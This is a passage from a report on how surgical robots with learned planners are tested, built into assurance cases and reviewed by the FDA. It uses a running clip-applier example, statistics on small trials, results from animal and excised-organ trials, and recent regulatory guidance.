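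If one trial fails, a team that planned for this needs 473 trials in total, instead of 299, to show a failure rate below 1%. If the team changes the gate after the failure, it must restart the count because the earlier trials tested a different gate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If the measuring equipment can't detect a 1 mm intrusion into a no-go zone, 299 trials without a recorded intrusion are weak evidence that the gate prevents such intrusions.

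The formula also requires independent trials, and repeats on one phantom are not independent. They share the same anatomy, lighting, camera position and calibration. If the gate can handle that phantom, it will probably succeed every time, and a duct of a different shape may still defeat it. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number per phantom, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same phantom. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials on one phantom are worth about two independent ones. Ten trials on each of 30 phantoms are worth about 55, enough to rule out a failure rate above 5.4%. The team cannot estimate the correlation from trials that all succeeded, so the cautious choice is to count phantoms instead of trials. For the same reason, the 300 stops in the timing test are evidence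 about one robot and not about every robot of that model.

### From test results to an assurance case

An assurance case shows reviewers how the test results support the claim that the robot is safe. It is a structured argument that supports each claim with narrower claims and, ultimately, with evidence. When the argument is about safety, engineers also call it a safety case.

York's AMLAS method is a way to build a safety argument for a single machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through the method for a pedestrian braking system and reports that AMLAS produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. Redundancy from a component without machine learning, such as a conventional gate, can reduce what must be shown about the learned planner.

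Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that AMLAS is mainly for conventional networks, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models. In the clip example, it should work for the tracker that follows the surgeon's mark, but it suits a planner that generates motion less well. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) extend AMLAS to policies that learn by trial and error in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers argument structures for cars whose models turn images and language into actions. A surgical team would have to adapt either approach.

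SACE covers the whole robot. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, both within its defined operating conditions and outside them. For each safety requirement that a team verifies by testing, the July 2026 version asks for evidence that the system passed the tests, that there were enough of them, and that the results are trustworthy. In the short version below for the clip example, the invented rates from the hazard analysis multiply to the rate in the top claim (1/200 × 1/50 × 4/5 = 1/12,500):

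- Top claim: within the stated conditions, the robot injures the main bile duct in at most 1 of 12,500 clips.
  - Claim 1: the planner heads for the wrong duct in at most 1 of 200 clips. Evidence: trials on many different anatomies.
  - Claim 2: the surgeon and the gate together miss at most 1 in 50 of these errors.
    - Claim 2a: the surgeon marks the cystic duct, even when the planner has chosen the wrong one. Evidence: a study with surgeons.
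    - Claim 2b: the tracker keeps the mark on that duct. Evidence: an AMLAS safety case for the tracker.
    - Claim 2c: the gate refuses to close the jaws more than 3 mm from the mark. Evidence: fault injection and a proof of the distance check.
    - Claim 2d: the gate stops the tip within 2 mm. Evidence: timing tests under load.
  - Claim 3: at most four in five of the errors that both miss injure the main bile duct. Evidence: trials on animal tissue.
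- Companion claim: outside the stated conditions, the robot stops safely and the surgeon takes over. Evidence: tests of the fallbacks and of the takeover.

Claim 2a is the weakest, because neither the tracker nor the gate can correct a wrong mark. In the experiment by Morais and colleagues, surgeons accepted 61% of the wrong suggestions.

The team can test this link without waiting for rare errors in ordinary operations. To support claim 2, it needs 149 misleading cases in which the surgeon and the gate together miss no errors, far fewer than the roughly 37,400 injury-free clips needed to demonstrate the top claim directly. Each case should show a different anatomy, and the study needs many surgeons, because decisions about the same anatomy or by the same surgeon are not independent. Surgeons who expect an error in every case will also be more alert than in routine work. Mixing in ordinary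 cases would reduce this effect, but if only 1 case in 20 is misleading, the study needs 2,980 cases in total.

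## What trials of autonomous surgery have shown

The assurance case for the clip example allows the planner to head for the wrong duct in at most 1 of 200 clips. A team would need about 600 clips without such an error, each on a different anatomy, to demonstrate this at 95% confidence. The best-known trial of a learned surgical policy used eight gallbladders from dead pigs, and trials in living animals have been even smaller.

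### From simulation to comparative trials

The IDEAL framework, first published in 2009, gives surgical researchers a common order for their trials: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* lists three ways in which surgery differs from drug trials, which are designed for a finished product. The result depends on the skill of the surgeon and team, developers keep changing a device during early use, and surgeons and patients often have preferences that make random assignment difficult.

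The SAGES white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* reports that Marcus and colleagues recommend testing a surgical robot's AI separately and then in simulators (stage 0) before the first patient. The first patients follow in stages 1 and 2a. In stage 2b, several hospitals study larger groups, partly to agree on which patients and procedures a comparative trial should include. The table places the usual types of trial in this order.

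| Type of trial | IDEAL stage | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | Many repeats, including dangerous situations | Whether real tissue and cameras behave the same way |
| Phantom | 0 | The real robot, with its delays and calibration errors | Real tissue |
| Excised organ | 0 | Real tissue and natural differences in anatomy | Breathing, bleeding, smoke and urgency |
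| Live animal | 0 | A living body and its recovery | Human anatomy and disease |
| First patients | 1 and 2a | Human anatomy and a clinical team | Results with other surgeons and hospitals |
| Larger patient series | 2b | More surgeons, hospitals and patients | Whether the robot is better than the usual treatment |
| Comparative trial | 3 | Outcomes compared with the usual treatment | Rare or late harm |
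| Long-term monitoring | 4 | Rare or late harm | Events that nobody reports |

Stage 1 of IDEAL involves fewer than ten highly selected patients, according to *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*. But *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts IDEAL to medical AI, advises against judging an algorithm's maturity by a fixed number of patients, because an algorithm may have learned from millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live use.

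Even teleoperated robots have rarely completed all the evaluation stages. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found most of them at stages 0 to 2b, and only Intuitive's had completed every stage. The learned policies described below that clip or cut soft tissue are all still at stage 0.

### Choosing a policy in simulation

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses a learned simulator, a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot carried out a policy's actions. The researchers tested a single-camera version of the SRT-H policy on nine pig tissues kept out of the training data. The policy had to place the first and third clips and cut the cystic duct. Its failures in the simulator included missing the duct with the scissors and cutting the wrong tube.

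Each task had three trials per tissue, and the majority result decided the outcome. This reduces the effect of a single misjudged video but hides some failures. A policy that fails independently in 20% of trials will fail at least two out of three trials only about 10% of the time. Majority voting is a poor way to score wrong cuts, because a single one can injure the patient.

Before their live trials, Yee and colleagues used a physics simulator to compare 31 policy designs, each in 16 attempts at appendix removal. The best design lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed the jaws on tissue in 81% of attempts. In the other 19%, the shaft moved more than 10 mm from the pivot. When the same policy ran for about 18 minutes on a rabbit cadaver, the shaft moved at most 0.23 mm from the pivot. The simulator probably overestimated this hazard, though 18 minutes is a short test.

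When Yee and colleagues retrained more layers of the policy's image network, its error on recorded demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but pivot violations in the simulator rose from 6% to 69%. A team therefore cannot approve a retrained planner just because it reproduces recordings more closely.

Replanning more often also made the policy less safe. When the robot executed one step of each chunk instead of three, pivot violations rose from 19% to 69%. A gate that repeatedly rejects the rest of a chunk could have a similar effect because it also forces the policy to replan early. This is another reason to test the planner and gate together.

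Foundation models, which learn from large datasets for many tasks, have not yet done well in these trials. Yee and colleagues adapted GR00T-H, a foundation model for medical robots, to appendix removal. They tested 24 saved versions, and none closed the instrument's jaws on tissue. Two general-purpose models on the Dresden platform also failed every attempt. All three models had only small surgical datasets for their final training, so more data may improve the results.

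The Open-H-Embodiment collection, released with GR00T-H, includes recordings of 99 human gallbladder removals with CMR Surgical's Versius robot, according to *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026). Surgeons controlled the robot in all 99 operations, so the recordings can help train a policy but are not evidence that a policy can operate on patients.

### STAR: sewing bowel in live pigs

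STAR was the first robot to sew soft tissue in living animals largely by itself. In 2016, Shademan and colleagues reported that it had joined two ends of pig bowel in open surgery. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, STAR outperformed surgeons on several tasks, but under carefully controlled conditions.

In 2022, Saeidi and colleagues repeated the operation laparoscopically in four pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that STAR placed the needle more consistently than expert surgeons and varied less in the spacing and depth of its stitches. In the later live tests, it placed 66.28% of stitches correctly at the first attempt. The rest needed about one more attempt each, for an average of 0.34 extra attempts per stitch overall.

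Axel Krieger, who led the project, said that STAR had needed specially marked tissue, a highly controlled environment and a preset plan (The Robot Report, *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal*, 2025). STAR is therefore good evidence that a robot can place stitches accurately in a living animal after a person has approved where they go, but it is little evidence about a policy that chooses its own motion from images.

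### SRT-H: clipping and cutting on excised gallbladders

Krieger's group took a different approach with *SRT-H*, in which neural networks choose both the next step and the motion. The robot performs 17 steps of a gallbladder removal. It grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube and cuts between them, then does the same to the second tube. After each clip or cut, it returns to its starting position.

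The training data came from 34 pig gallbladders and comprised more than 18,000 demonstrations, or about 20 hours of recordings (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *ImitateCholec*). According to the paper, two research assistants without a clinical background made the recordings after a surgical resident trained them, although The Robot Report attributes the videos to university surgeons. To reuse each organ, the assistants practised with clips that could not lock and stopped the scissors before the blades closed. They also started some recordings from a deliberate error, such as a misplaced instrument, and then demonstrated how to recover.

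*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, describes two networks that divide the task. Every three seconds, the upper network takes the five latest endoscope frames and outputs the next step, a correction in words, and a yes-or-no flag that determines whether the lower network receives the step or the correction. The lower network also uses cameras on the instruments' wrists and generates about two seconds of motion at a time.

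The upper network chose the right step 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction from 18 options only 70% of the time. In one of the project's videos, the clip applier reaches around both tubes, and the upper network redirects it to one. A gate that checked only speed and position could miss this error, because the clip applier is almost in the right place. However, the upper network cannot replace a gate, because an error could continue for three seconds before the next correction, long enough for the clip applier in the running example to travel 60 mm.

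SRT-H completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. People loaded the clips and changed the instruments during planned pauses, but they did not help with the surgical steps. The policy also performed well when the researchers changed the starting position or added red dye to imitate blood.

In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved its instruments less than an expert surgeon did, and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. The researchers had modified the instruments so that they could not clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore covers movement and speed but not the quality of the clips.

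### What eight successes prove

Eight successes in eight attempts do not mean that the true success rate is 100%. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the success rate p at which eight successes in a row would have a probability of only 2.5%:

p⁸ = 0.025, so p = 0.63

The true success rate could therefore be as low as 63%. The one-sided formula for failure-free trials gives a lower limit of 69% because it puts the whole 5% error probability on one side. The Dresden policy succeeded in 17 of 20 phantom trials, which gives an interval of 62% to 97%, so the two results are compatible with the same true success rate.

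Counting the 17 steps on each organ separately does not make the result much stronger. If all 136 steps were independent, each would have a success rate of at least 97.3%. But a procedure needs 17 successes in a row, and 0.973¹⁷ is again about 63%. For the procedure to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.7% of the time.

The interval also applies only to organs like those tested. Before recording, Hansen and colleagues dissected each gallbladder until both tubes were clearly visible, and they excluded about 10% of the tissues because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. If they chose the test organs the same way, the trial left out the cases in which a wrong clip is most likely.

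The set-up may have ruled out the most serious error, clipping the main bile duct. In the recordings, a clamp closed the open end of the cystic duct, which suggests that the duct was no longer connected to the main bile duct. The policy had to tell the left tube from the right one, usually the cystic duct from the artery. If the test organs had the same set-up, SRT-H's perfect score is no evidence of how often the policy would clip the main bile duct.

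*EndoRSI* (2026) handles small samples more carefully. The researchers tested policies that steer an endoscopic robot through excised pig windpipes. They used six windpipes in two groups of three, made seven attempts per windpipe with each policy, and treated repeated attempts on the same windpipe as technical repeats rather than independent evidence. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts on the same windpipe, 21 attempts on three windpipes provide about as much information as five independent attempts.

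### What an excised organ lacks

In Hansen and colleagues' set-up, breathing did not move the excised gallbladder. A third robot arm held it upright and a rack supported it from below, so it hardly moved between steps. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* lists breathing, bowel movement and deformation among the difficulties of operating on living tissue.

Breathing can move the incisions that a robot's instruments pass through as well as the organ it is operating on. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* describes surgeons remotely controlling humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from two live pigs. The pivot points at the incisions shifted as the animals breathed and the robots' bases drifted. Because an excised organ in an open frame has no abdominal wall around it, tests on one cannot show whether a robot would injure the wall.

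Excised tissue also has no blood pressure. Red dye can test whether a policy still recognises a tube of another colour, but it does not spurt from a cut artery or cover the tissue again after the team has cleared it. Global Times' *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery* reports that bile spilled and the liver bled slightly in the second pig of the humanoid trial. The team controlled both with suction and electrosurgery, whereas a policy limited to clipping and cutting would have had no suitable response.

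Trials in which the robot cuts with scissors don't produce smoke, which can cause a network to misjudge the phase of an operation. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) report that, on kidney removal videos, their network correctly recognised 87–97% of the active phases but only 74% of the idle ones. When smoke or blood interrupted the surgery, the network sometimes still reported an active phase.

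Gao and colleagues expect these errors to have little effect on their robot's camera work, because no critical surgical actions take place in an idle phase. The same errors could be dangerous in a gate that uses the phase to permit cutting, since the gate would allow a cut when the view was lost.

A robot operating on an excised organ can wait ten minutes for a new clip, or hold its position after the safety gate refuses a command, without causing harm. A trial on excised tissue can therefore count needless refusals, but it cannot measure the harm they would do to a bleeding patient.

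### Learned policies in live animals

The clearest live test of a learned policy that cuts tissue is the appendix removal by Yee and colleagues in September 2026. The policy completed the operation in three of four rabbits. In those three, the robot went from the first grasp to the electrosurgical cut without the surgeon touching the instruments.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
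| Appendix removed by the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | none |
| Electrosurgery | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | none |
| Largest pivot error | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | none |

In the fourth rabbit, one arm was in an awkward joint position when the surgeon handed over control. The controller's joint-limit check stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The success rate is between 19% and 99% if this case counts as a failure, and between 29% and 100% if it is left out. The range without this case describes the policy more closely, but the range that includes it is more relevant to a hospital, which would still need another way to complete the operation.

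All four rabbits survived the week of observation, including the one whose operation the surgeon completed. That is reassuring, but the policy controlled the robot for only 66 seconds in total, so a dangerous error that occurred once every ten minutes would probably not have appeared.

The surgeon also selected each phase, and the phase network agreed with that choice in only 24.6% of control steps. In simulation, replacing the correct phase with the output of a similar network reduced the share of approaches completed without a violation from 81% to 25%. The live success rate therefore applies to the policy with a surgeon selecting the phase.

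In other live trials, robots have had less to do. Yee and colleagues report that Long and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation, then tested them in a live animal on pulling tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips, without electrosurgery. Gao and colleagues' robot controlled the endoscope throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs while surgeons operated, and kept the view steadier than human assistants did. It worked for much longer than the robot in the rabbits, but its errors would be less dangerous because it controlled a camera rather than a cutting tool.

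The most ambitious claim comes from the weakest source, a law firm's article. Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck* describes the Toumai robot removing a live pig's gallbladder without human intervention. The AI reportedly trained on 23,000 recorded operations, completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and finished the rest with "minimal correction". Without a definition of a step or a record of the corrections, an assessor cannot compare the 88% with STAR's 66% of stitches.

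### First use in patients

Other reports describe AI-guided robots used in patients, but for different tasks. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes a Horizon Surgical robot that has had its first trial in people. The robot's AI identifies tissues inside the eye from camera images and optical scans, and uses this information to guide the robot's arms. The article presents more automation as a goal for future versions, so the trial is not evidence that a policy can operate alone.

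In April 2026, a team in Virginia announced the first spine operation with a robotic function called Stealth AXiS Autopilot. The announcement, reproduced in BriefGlance's *AI-Powered Robot Autopilot Used in World-First Spine Surgery* (2026), includes figures of a 76% reduction in radiation and an 11-fold reduction in the risk of repeat surgery. These figures come from earlier robotic systems, and a single operation with the new function could not have established either.

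### What the safeguards contributed

In most of these trials, people or conventional software could stop or correct the robot. The table lists the main safeguards and how the researchers recorded interventions.

| Trial | Active safeguards | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2016 | An operator monitored every sub-step | The robot completed 57.8% of the suturing autonomously |
| STAR, 2022 | An operator approved plans and corrected missed stitches; software rejected plans with predicted collisions | The robot completed more than 83% autonomously |
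| *SRT-H*, 2025 | The upper network corrected the lower one; people could give spoken corrections | None by people during the eight tests; self-corrections counted |
| Yee and colleagues, 2026 | The surgeon selected phases and could take over; software limited joints, pivot error and electrosurgery | One automatic stop before the policy moved |
| *EndoRSI*, 2026 | Emergency stop | Emergency stops counted separately from ordinary failures |

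A success rate under supervision combines the policy's performance with that of its supervisor. Suppose the policy would succeed by itself in a share p of operations, and the supervisor rescues a share r of the others. The observed success rate is then

s = p + (1 − p)r

A policy that succeeds 70% of the time on its own reaches a 97% success rate with a supervisor who rescues 90% of its failures, and a policy that succeeds only 40% of the time reaches the same rate if the supervisor rescues 95%. The two would perform very differently without supervision, and only a count of the interventions can distinguish them. This count can still overstate a policy's failures, because a cautious supervisor may stop motions that would have been harmless.

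A gate is hard to judge from a trial in which the policy may never have made a request that the gate should block. In the rabbit trial, electrosurgery required a closed jaw, and the jaw was closed in all 108 samples recorded with the current on. The complete system therefore met the condition, but if the policy never requested current with an open jaw, the trial did not test the check that would have blocked it. Similarly, the pivot error never came near the 5 mm limit under policy control. All the readings above 5 mm that day occurred while a person was controlling the robot remotely.

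Hu and colleagues tested their barrier filter more directly by running the same policy with and without it on the da Vinci Research Kit. Switching off a safeguard for comparison would be hard to justify in a live animal. A team running an animal trial can instead log every proposed motion and the gate's decision, then replay the refused motions in simulation. It can also send deliberately harmful proposals to the gate while the motors are disconnected. Without such data, a successful operation gives almost no information about how many errors the gate would catch.

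### Robots that carry out an approved plan

Some robots already remove tissue autonomously in routine care. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes AquaBeam, the Aquablation robot, as the first FDA-cleared robot to do so. TSolution One, which mills bone, is one of the three cleared robots with level 3 autonomy.

Unlike learned policies so far, these robots have been compared with standard surgery on outcomes that matter to patients. In the WATER trial, Gilling and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 181 men to Aquablation or to the standard operation, in which a surgeon removes prostate tissue with an electric loop. Symptoms improved by a similar amount in both groups after six months. The studies of STAR and SRT-H mostly measured stitches, completed steps and movement instead.

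Results for bone-milling robots have been more mixed. Honl and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients to hip replacement by hand or with ROBODOC, a forerunner of TSolution One. Surgeons had to abandon the robot in 13 of 74 operations (18%) and finish by hand. Reporting only the completed robotic operations would have hidden these conversions. Dislocations were also more common in the robot group.

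The evidence from these robots applies only partly to learned planners, because they give the surgeon no complete path to approve. Engineers can also check a finished bone cut against its plan, but when a policy chooses its motion from images, there is no plan to check against.

Bone-milling robots and learned planners are also likely to make different errors. A bone-milling robot can cut in the wrong place if its trackers slip or the scan does not match the bone, but the surgeon can check for both before cutting. A learned planner can misinterpret an image at any moment, even when every sensor is working. Good results with one version of the planner may not hold after retraining, whereas the same milling program can follow a different approved plan for each patient.

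Experience with foot pedals, emergency stops and conversion to manual surgery transfers better. A team developing the clip applier could use ROBODOC's conversion rate to estimate how often a surgeon will need to finish by hand. The team would still need its own trials to measure how often the planner chooses the wrong duct.

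## How regulators review the system and its updates

Even with good trial results, the clip applier's manufacturer cannot sell it until a regulator or an authorised reviewer has accepted the evidence. The FDA reviews the evidence in the United States, and independent organisations called notified bodies review it in the European Union. Neither has rules specifically for surgical robots with learned planners, so the manufacturer has to work out how the general rules apply.

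### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A surgical robot can reach the market by one of three routes:

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A comparable device, the predicate, is already legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate | Clearance |
| De Novo | No predicate exists, and the risk is low to moderate | General and special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | A new type of device, which later devices can use as a predicate |
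| Premarket approval | The device is in class III, the highest-risk class | The device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials | Approval of that device alone |

Special controls are requirements for one type of device, such as a particular bench test or a warning in the instructions.

Teleoperated robots have mostly used the 510(k) route. RegDataLab's *510(k) K253986* lists a recent example, a class II device from Intuitive that the FDA cleared 89 days after receiving the submission on 12 December 2025. Intuitive had 198 other clearances on record.

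The FDA clears new surgical robots for specific operations rather than as general tools, and has done so since before 2021, according to Shapiro and Mullen (2021) in *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*. Medtronic's Hugo robot, for example, already had US clearance for urology but needed another clearance for general surgery, which includes gallbladder removal (Medtronic, 2026). Similarly, a clip applier cleared for the cystic duct would need further review before it could clip vessels in a kidney removal.

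### When autonomy rules out a predicate

A new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate if the two have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. The characteristics may differ if they raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and test data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

If the team names a teleoperated robot as the predicate, the FDA might accept that the intended use is the same, because both robots place clips during laparoscopic surgery. The difference in technology is a bigger obstacle. A reviewer has to check whether the teleoperated instrument follows the surgeon's hand accurately, but for the clip applier must also check whether the software steers the instrument to the right duct and what happens if it does not. The teleoperated robot's evidence does not cover this because its surgeon steers the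 instrument. The clip applier therefore raises a different question of safety, which probably rules out the predicate.

A surgical robot that acts autonomously can still qualify for 510(k) clearance. The FDA cleared the bone-milling robot TSolution One that way, and a reviewer can compare its cuts with the approved plan. The water-jet robot AquaBeam came to market through the De Novo route.

The FDA would not let the team combine two predicates by citing a teleoperated robot for the intended use and AquaBeam for the autonomous motion, because neither device would be comparable to the new system as a whole. The FDA calls this approach a split predicate.

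That leaves De Novo or premarket approval. Yang (2017), in *Medical robotics*, expected that the FDA would place some future robots in class III. The choice depends on whether special controls can reduce the risk enough, and the gate could help the manufacturer with this. A special control is difficult to write for a network with 53 million parameters. It is much easier to require that a robot stop within 2 mm or keep its jaws from closing more than 3 mm from the surgeon's mark, because a laboratory can test both. But these limits do not help if the mark is on the wrong duct. If the planner also chooses the duct and the surgeon only approves the choice, the case for class III is stronger.

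De Novo authorisations are gradually widening the range of predicates. McGuire reports in *Virtuoso Surgical nabs FDA authorization for robotic bladder lesions system* that the company's robot, whose instruments pass through an endoscope, is the first device of a new type. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) also lists a classification, published in September 2026, for a "cooperative powered surgical assist device" for ear, nose and throat surgery. The first company to get a learned planner through De Novo would create a predicate for its competitors, who could then use a 510(k) if their planners raised no further questions.

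According to SAGES (2025), a more basic problem is that the classification system assumes devices have fixed functions. A planner retrained every few weeks does not fit that assumption.

### What sufficed for Ottava

A teleoperated robot can need evidence from a clinical trial before the FDA authorises it. For example, the FDA granted Johnson & Johnson's Ottava De Novo authorisation in July 2026, after a 30-patient trial called FORTE.

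A trial of 30 patients is too small to rule out rare harm. If none of them had a serious complication, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Such a trial can still be reasonable for a teleoperated robot because a trained surgeon makes every decision, and bench tests can measure how well the instruments follow the surgeon's hands. The trial mainly confirms that a surgeon can complete the operation with the robot.

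A trial of this size would be too small to assess the clip applier's planner adequately. A planner that directed the applier toward the wrong duct in 1 of 50 clips, four times the rate that the assurance case allows, would have a 55% chance of making no such error in 30 patients. The manufacturer would therefore need a larger trial or strong evidence from elsewhere, such as tests on many different anatomies and a study of how surgeons respond to misleading cases. Ottava's trial is a poor precedent for the planner, though it is useful for the robot arm that carries out the plans.

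### The draft guidance on surgical robots

The FDA published draft guidance on premarket submissions for robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September 2026. It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but reviewers use it to decide what a complete submission should include.

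The draft applies to teleoperated, software-controlled robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and those with a console outside the operating room, though the FDA says some recommendations may be relevant to them. Medmarc also lists some robotic catheters among the exclusions.

The clip applier falls between these definitions. A surgeon supervises it and must hold a pedal down, which fits the scope, but the planner generates the motion, so the robot is also autonomous. A manufacturer should settle this with the FDA before designing its trials, and the agency offers pre-submission meetings for such questions.

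Even if the draft guidance does not formally apply, it is the best available list of what reviewers of surgical robots look at. Kelly (2026) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that the 50-page draft covers system stability and latency, instrument motion and position control, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training. The last column below contains suggestions, which are not from the FDA, for how a team could extend some of these topics to a planner and gate.

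| Topic in the draft | For a teleoperated robot | Additional evidence for the clip applier |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Delay from the surgeon's hand to the instrument, and from the camera to the display | Observation age at each step, including the worst case; time from a violation to standstill |
| Position control | How accurately the tip follows the handle | How far the tip strays from the approved path |
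| Visualisation | Whether the surgeon sees a clear, current image | Whether the gate detects a frozen or obscured image |
| Software | Tests of the control software | Segregation of the planner from the gate; results of fault injection |
| Cybersecurity | Protection of the console and its updates | Protection of the link from the planner to the gate, and of the network file |
| Clinical data | Whether surgeons can complete the operation safely | Interventions, refusals and takeovers, counted separately from successes |
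| Training | How to operate the console | How to notice a wrong target and take over |

A team can't simply copy the evidence for a teleoperated robot, and latency is one reason. A surgeon can slow down and adjust to a constant delay, but the planner's delay changes from chunk to chunk. An average observation age of 330 ms would look acceptable in a submission even if one motion in a thousand came from an image two seconds old.

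In a letter of 23 November 2026, the trade association AdvaMed urged the FDA to make its draft guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Struck (2026), in *Advanced Medical Technology Association Urges FDA to Make Robotically Assisted Surgical Device*. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want fewer cybersecurity requirements, consistency with other FDA guidance, and answers on animal testing and simulation.

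Less prescriptive guidance would have advantages for a gate. A fixed latency limit, for instance, might suit teleoperation but make no sense for a robot that moves at 4 mm/s. Lighter cybersecurity requirements are harder to justify for this design, because an attacker who can send messages to the gate can move an instrument inside a patient. Clearer advice on simulation would help most, since a team can test far more conditions in a simulator than in live animals.

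The FDA intends to finalise the robot guidance soon. MedTech Dive's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) lists it among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, along with guidance on AI-enabled devices, which has been in draft since January 2025. The AI guidance applies to a planner more directly than the robot guidance does. It covers what a submission should contain and how to design and develop the device throughout its life, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

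### The workshop on autonomous robots

The FDA scheduled a separate public workshop on the excluded robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. The agenda covered terminology, the main technical considerations, the likely benefits and risks of autonomous and remote operation, and future policy, including for robots still in development (Medmarc). The agency invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to describe their experience, to help it improve how it weighs benefits against risks (FDA, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities*, 2026).

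The definition of "autonomous" affects which rules apply. If it covered any motion that the surgeon does not command directly, a gate with hold-to-run control would not change the clip applier's category. The same gate might keep the robot within the scope of the draft guidance if the definition depended on supervision.

A surgical robot's benefit is also less obvious than a new drug's. A robot that places clips as well as a surgeon has no clear benefit for a patient who already has a surgeon. The case for a benefit is stronger where specialists are scarce. For example, the US health research agency ARPA-H has promised up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including robots that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

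Under Executive Order 14434, US agencies now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Both terms may appear on the FDA website during the transition, so a search for these documents may need both. The new term doesn't indicate how capable a device is, and an SI-enabled device may be a small network that measures a scan.

### Two axes of risk for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. A manufacturer can use the discussion paper to anticipate questions but cannot cite it as a standard that its robot meets.

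The paper covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. A diffusion policy could fit this definition, but the examples in published summaries concern risk scores, prescriptions and conversations with patients, so it is unclear whether the FDA had surgical motion in mind.

The proposed scheme grades a device on two axes. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the first as the device's activity, from giving information to acting autonomously. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. National Law Review describes the axes as autonomy and clinical significance, and writes that the paper does not specify them exactly. The scheme is therefore too loose for precise scores, but it can still separate the functions of the clip applier:

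| Function | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight the likely cystic duct on the screen | Informs | Severe if the surgeon relies on it |
| Suggest a clip site | Recommends an action | Severe |
| Move through free space while the surgeon holds the pedal | Acts under supervision | Usually limited, because the gate can stop the tip |
| Close the jaws after the surgeon confirms the site | Acts under supervision | Severe |
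| Choose the duct and close the jaws alone | Acts autonomously | Severe |

A gate can reduce the harm from some wrong outputs, such as a path that is too fast, but not from a smooth path to a duct that both the planner and the surgeon have misidentified. A team that claims that its gate lowers risk should therefore make the claim separately for each function.

The FDA is considering an evaluation method loosely based on how doctors train and qualify. The manufacturer would first test the device on non-clinical benchmarks and then confirm its performance under clinical conditions. Confirmation could range from tests on old patient data to a randomised trial, with shadow deployment in between (Mondaq). Old recordings and shadow deployment can both show whether a planner would have chosen the right duct, but not how it would recover from its own errors.

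The agency is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Counting injuries would be far too slow for this monitoring. If hospitals used the clip applier for 1,000 clips a month, it would injure about one patient a year at the target rate of 1 in 12,500. If an update doubled that rate, the average number of injuries in three months would rise from about a quarter to about half, which is too small a difference to detect.

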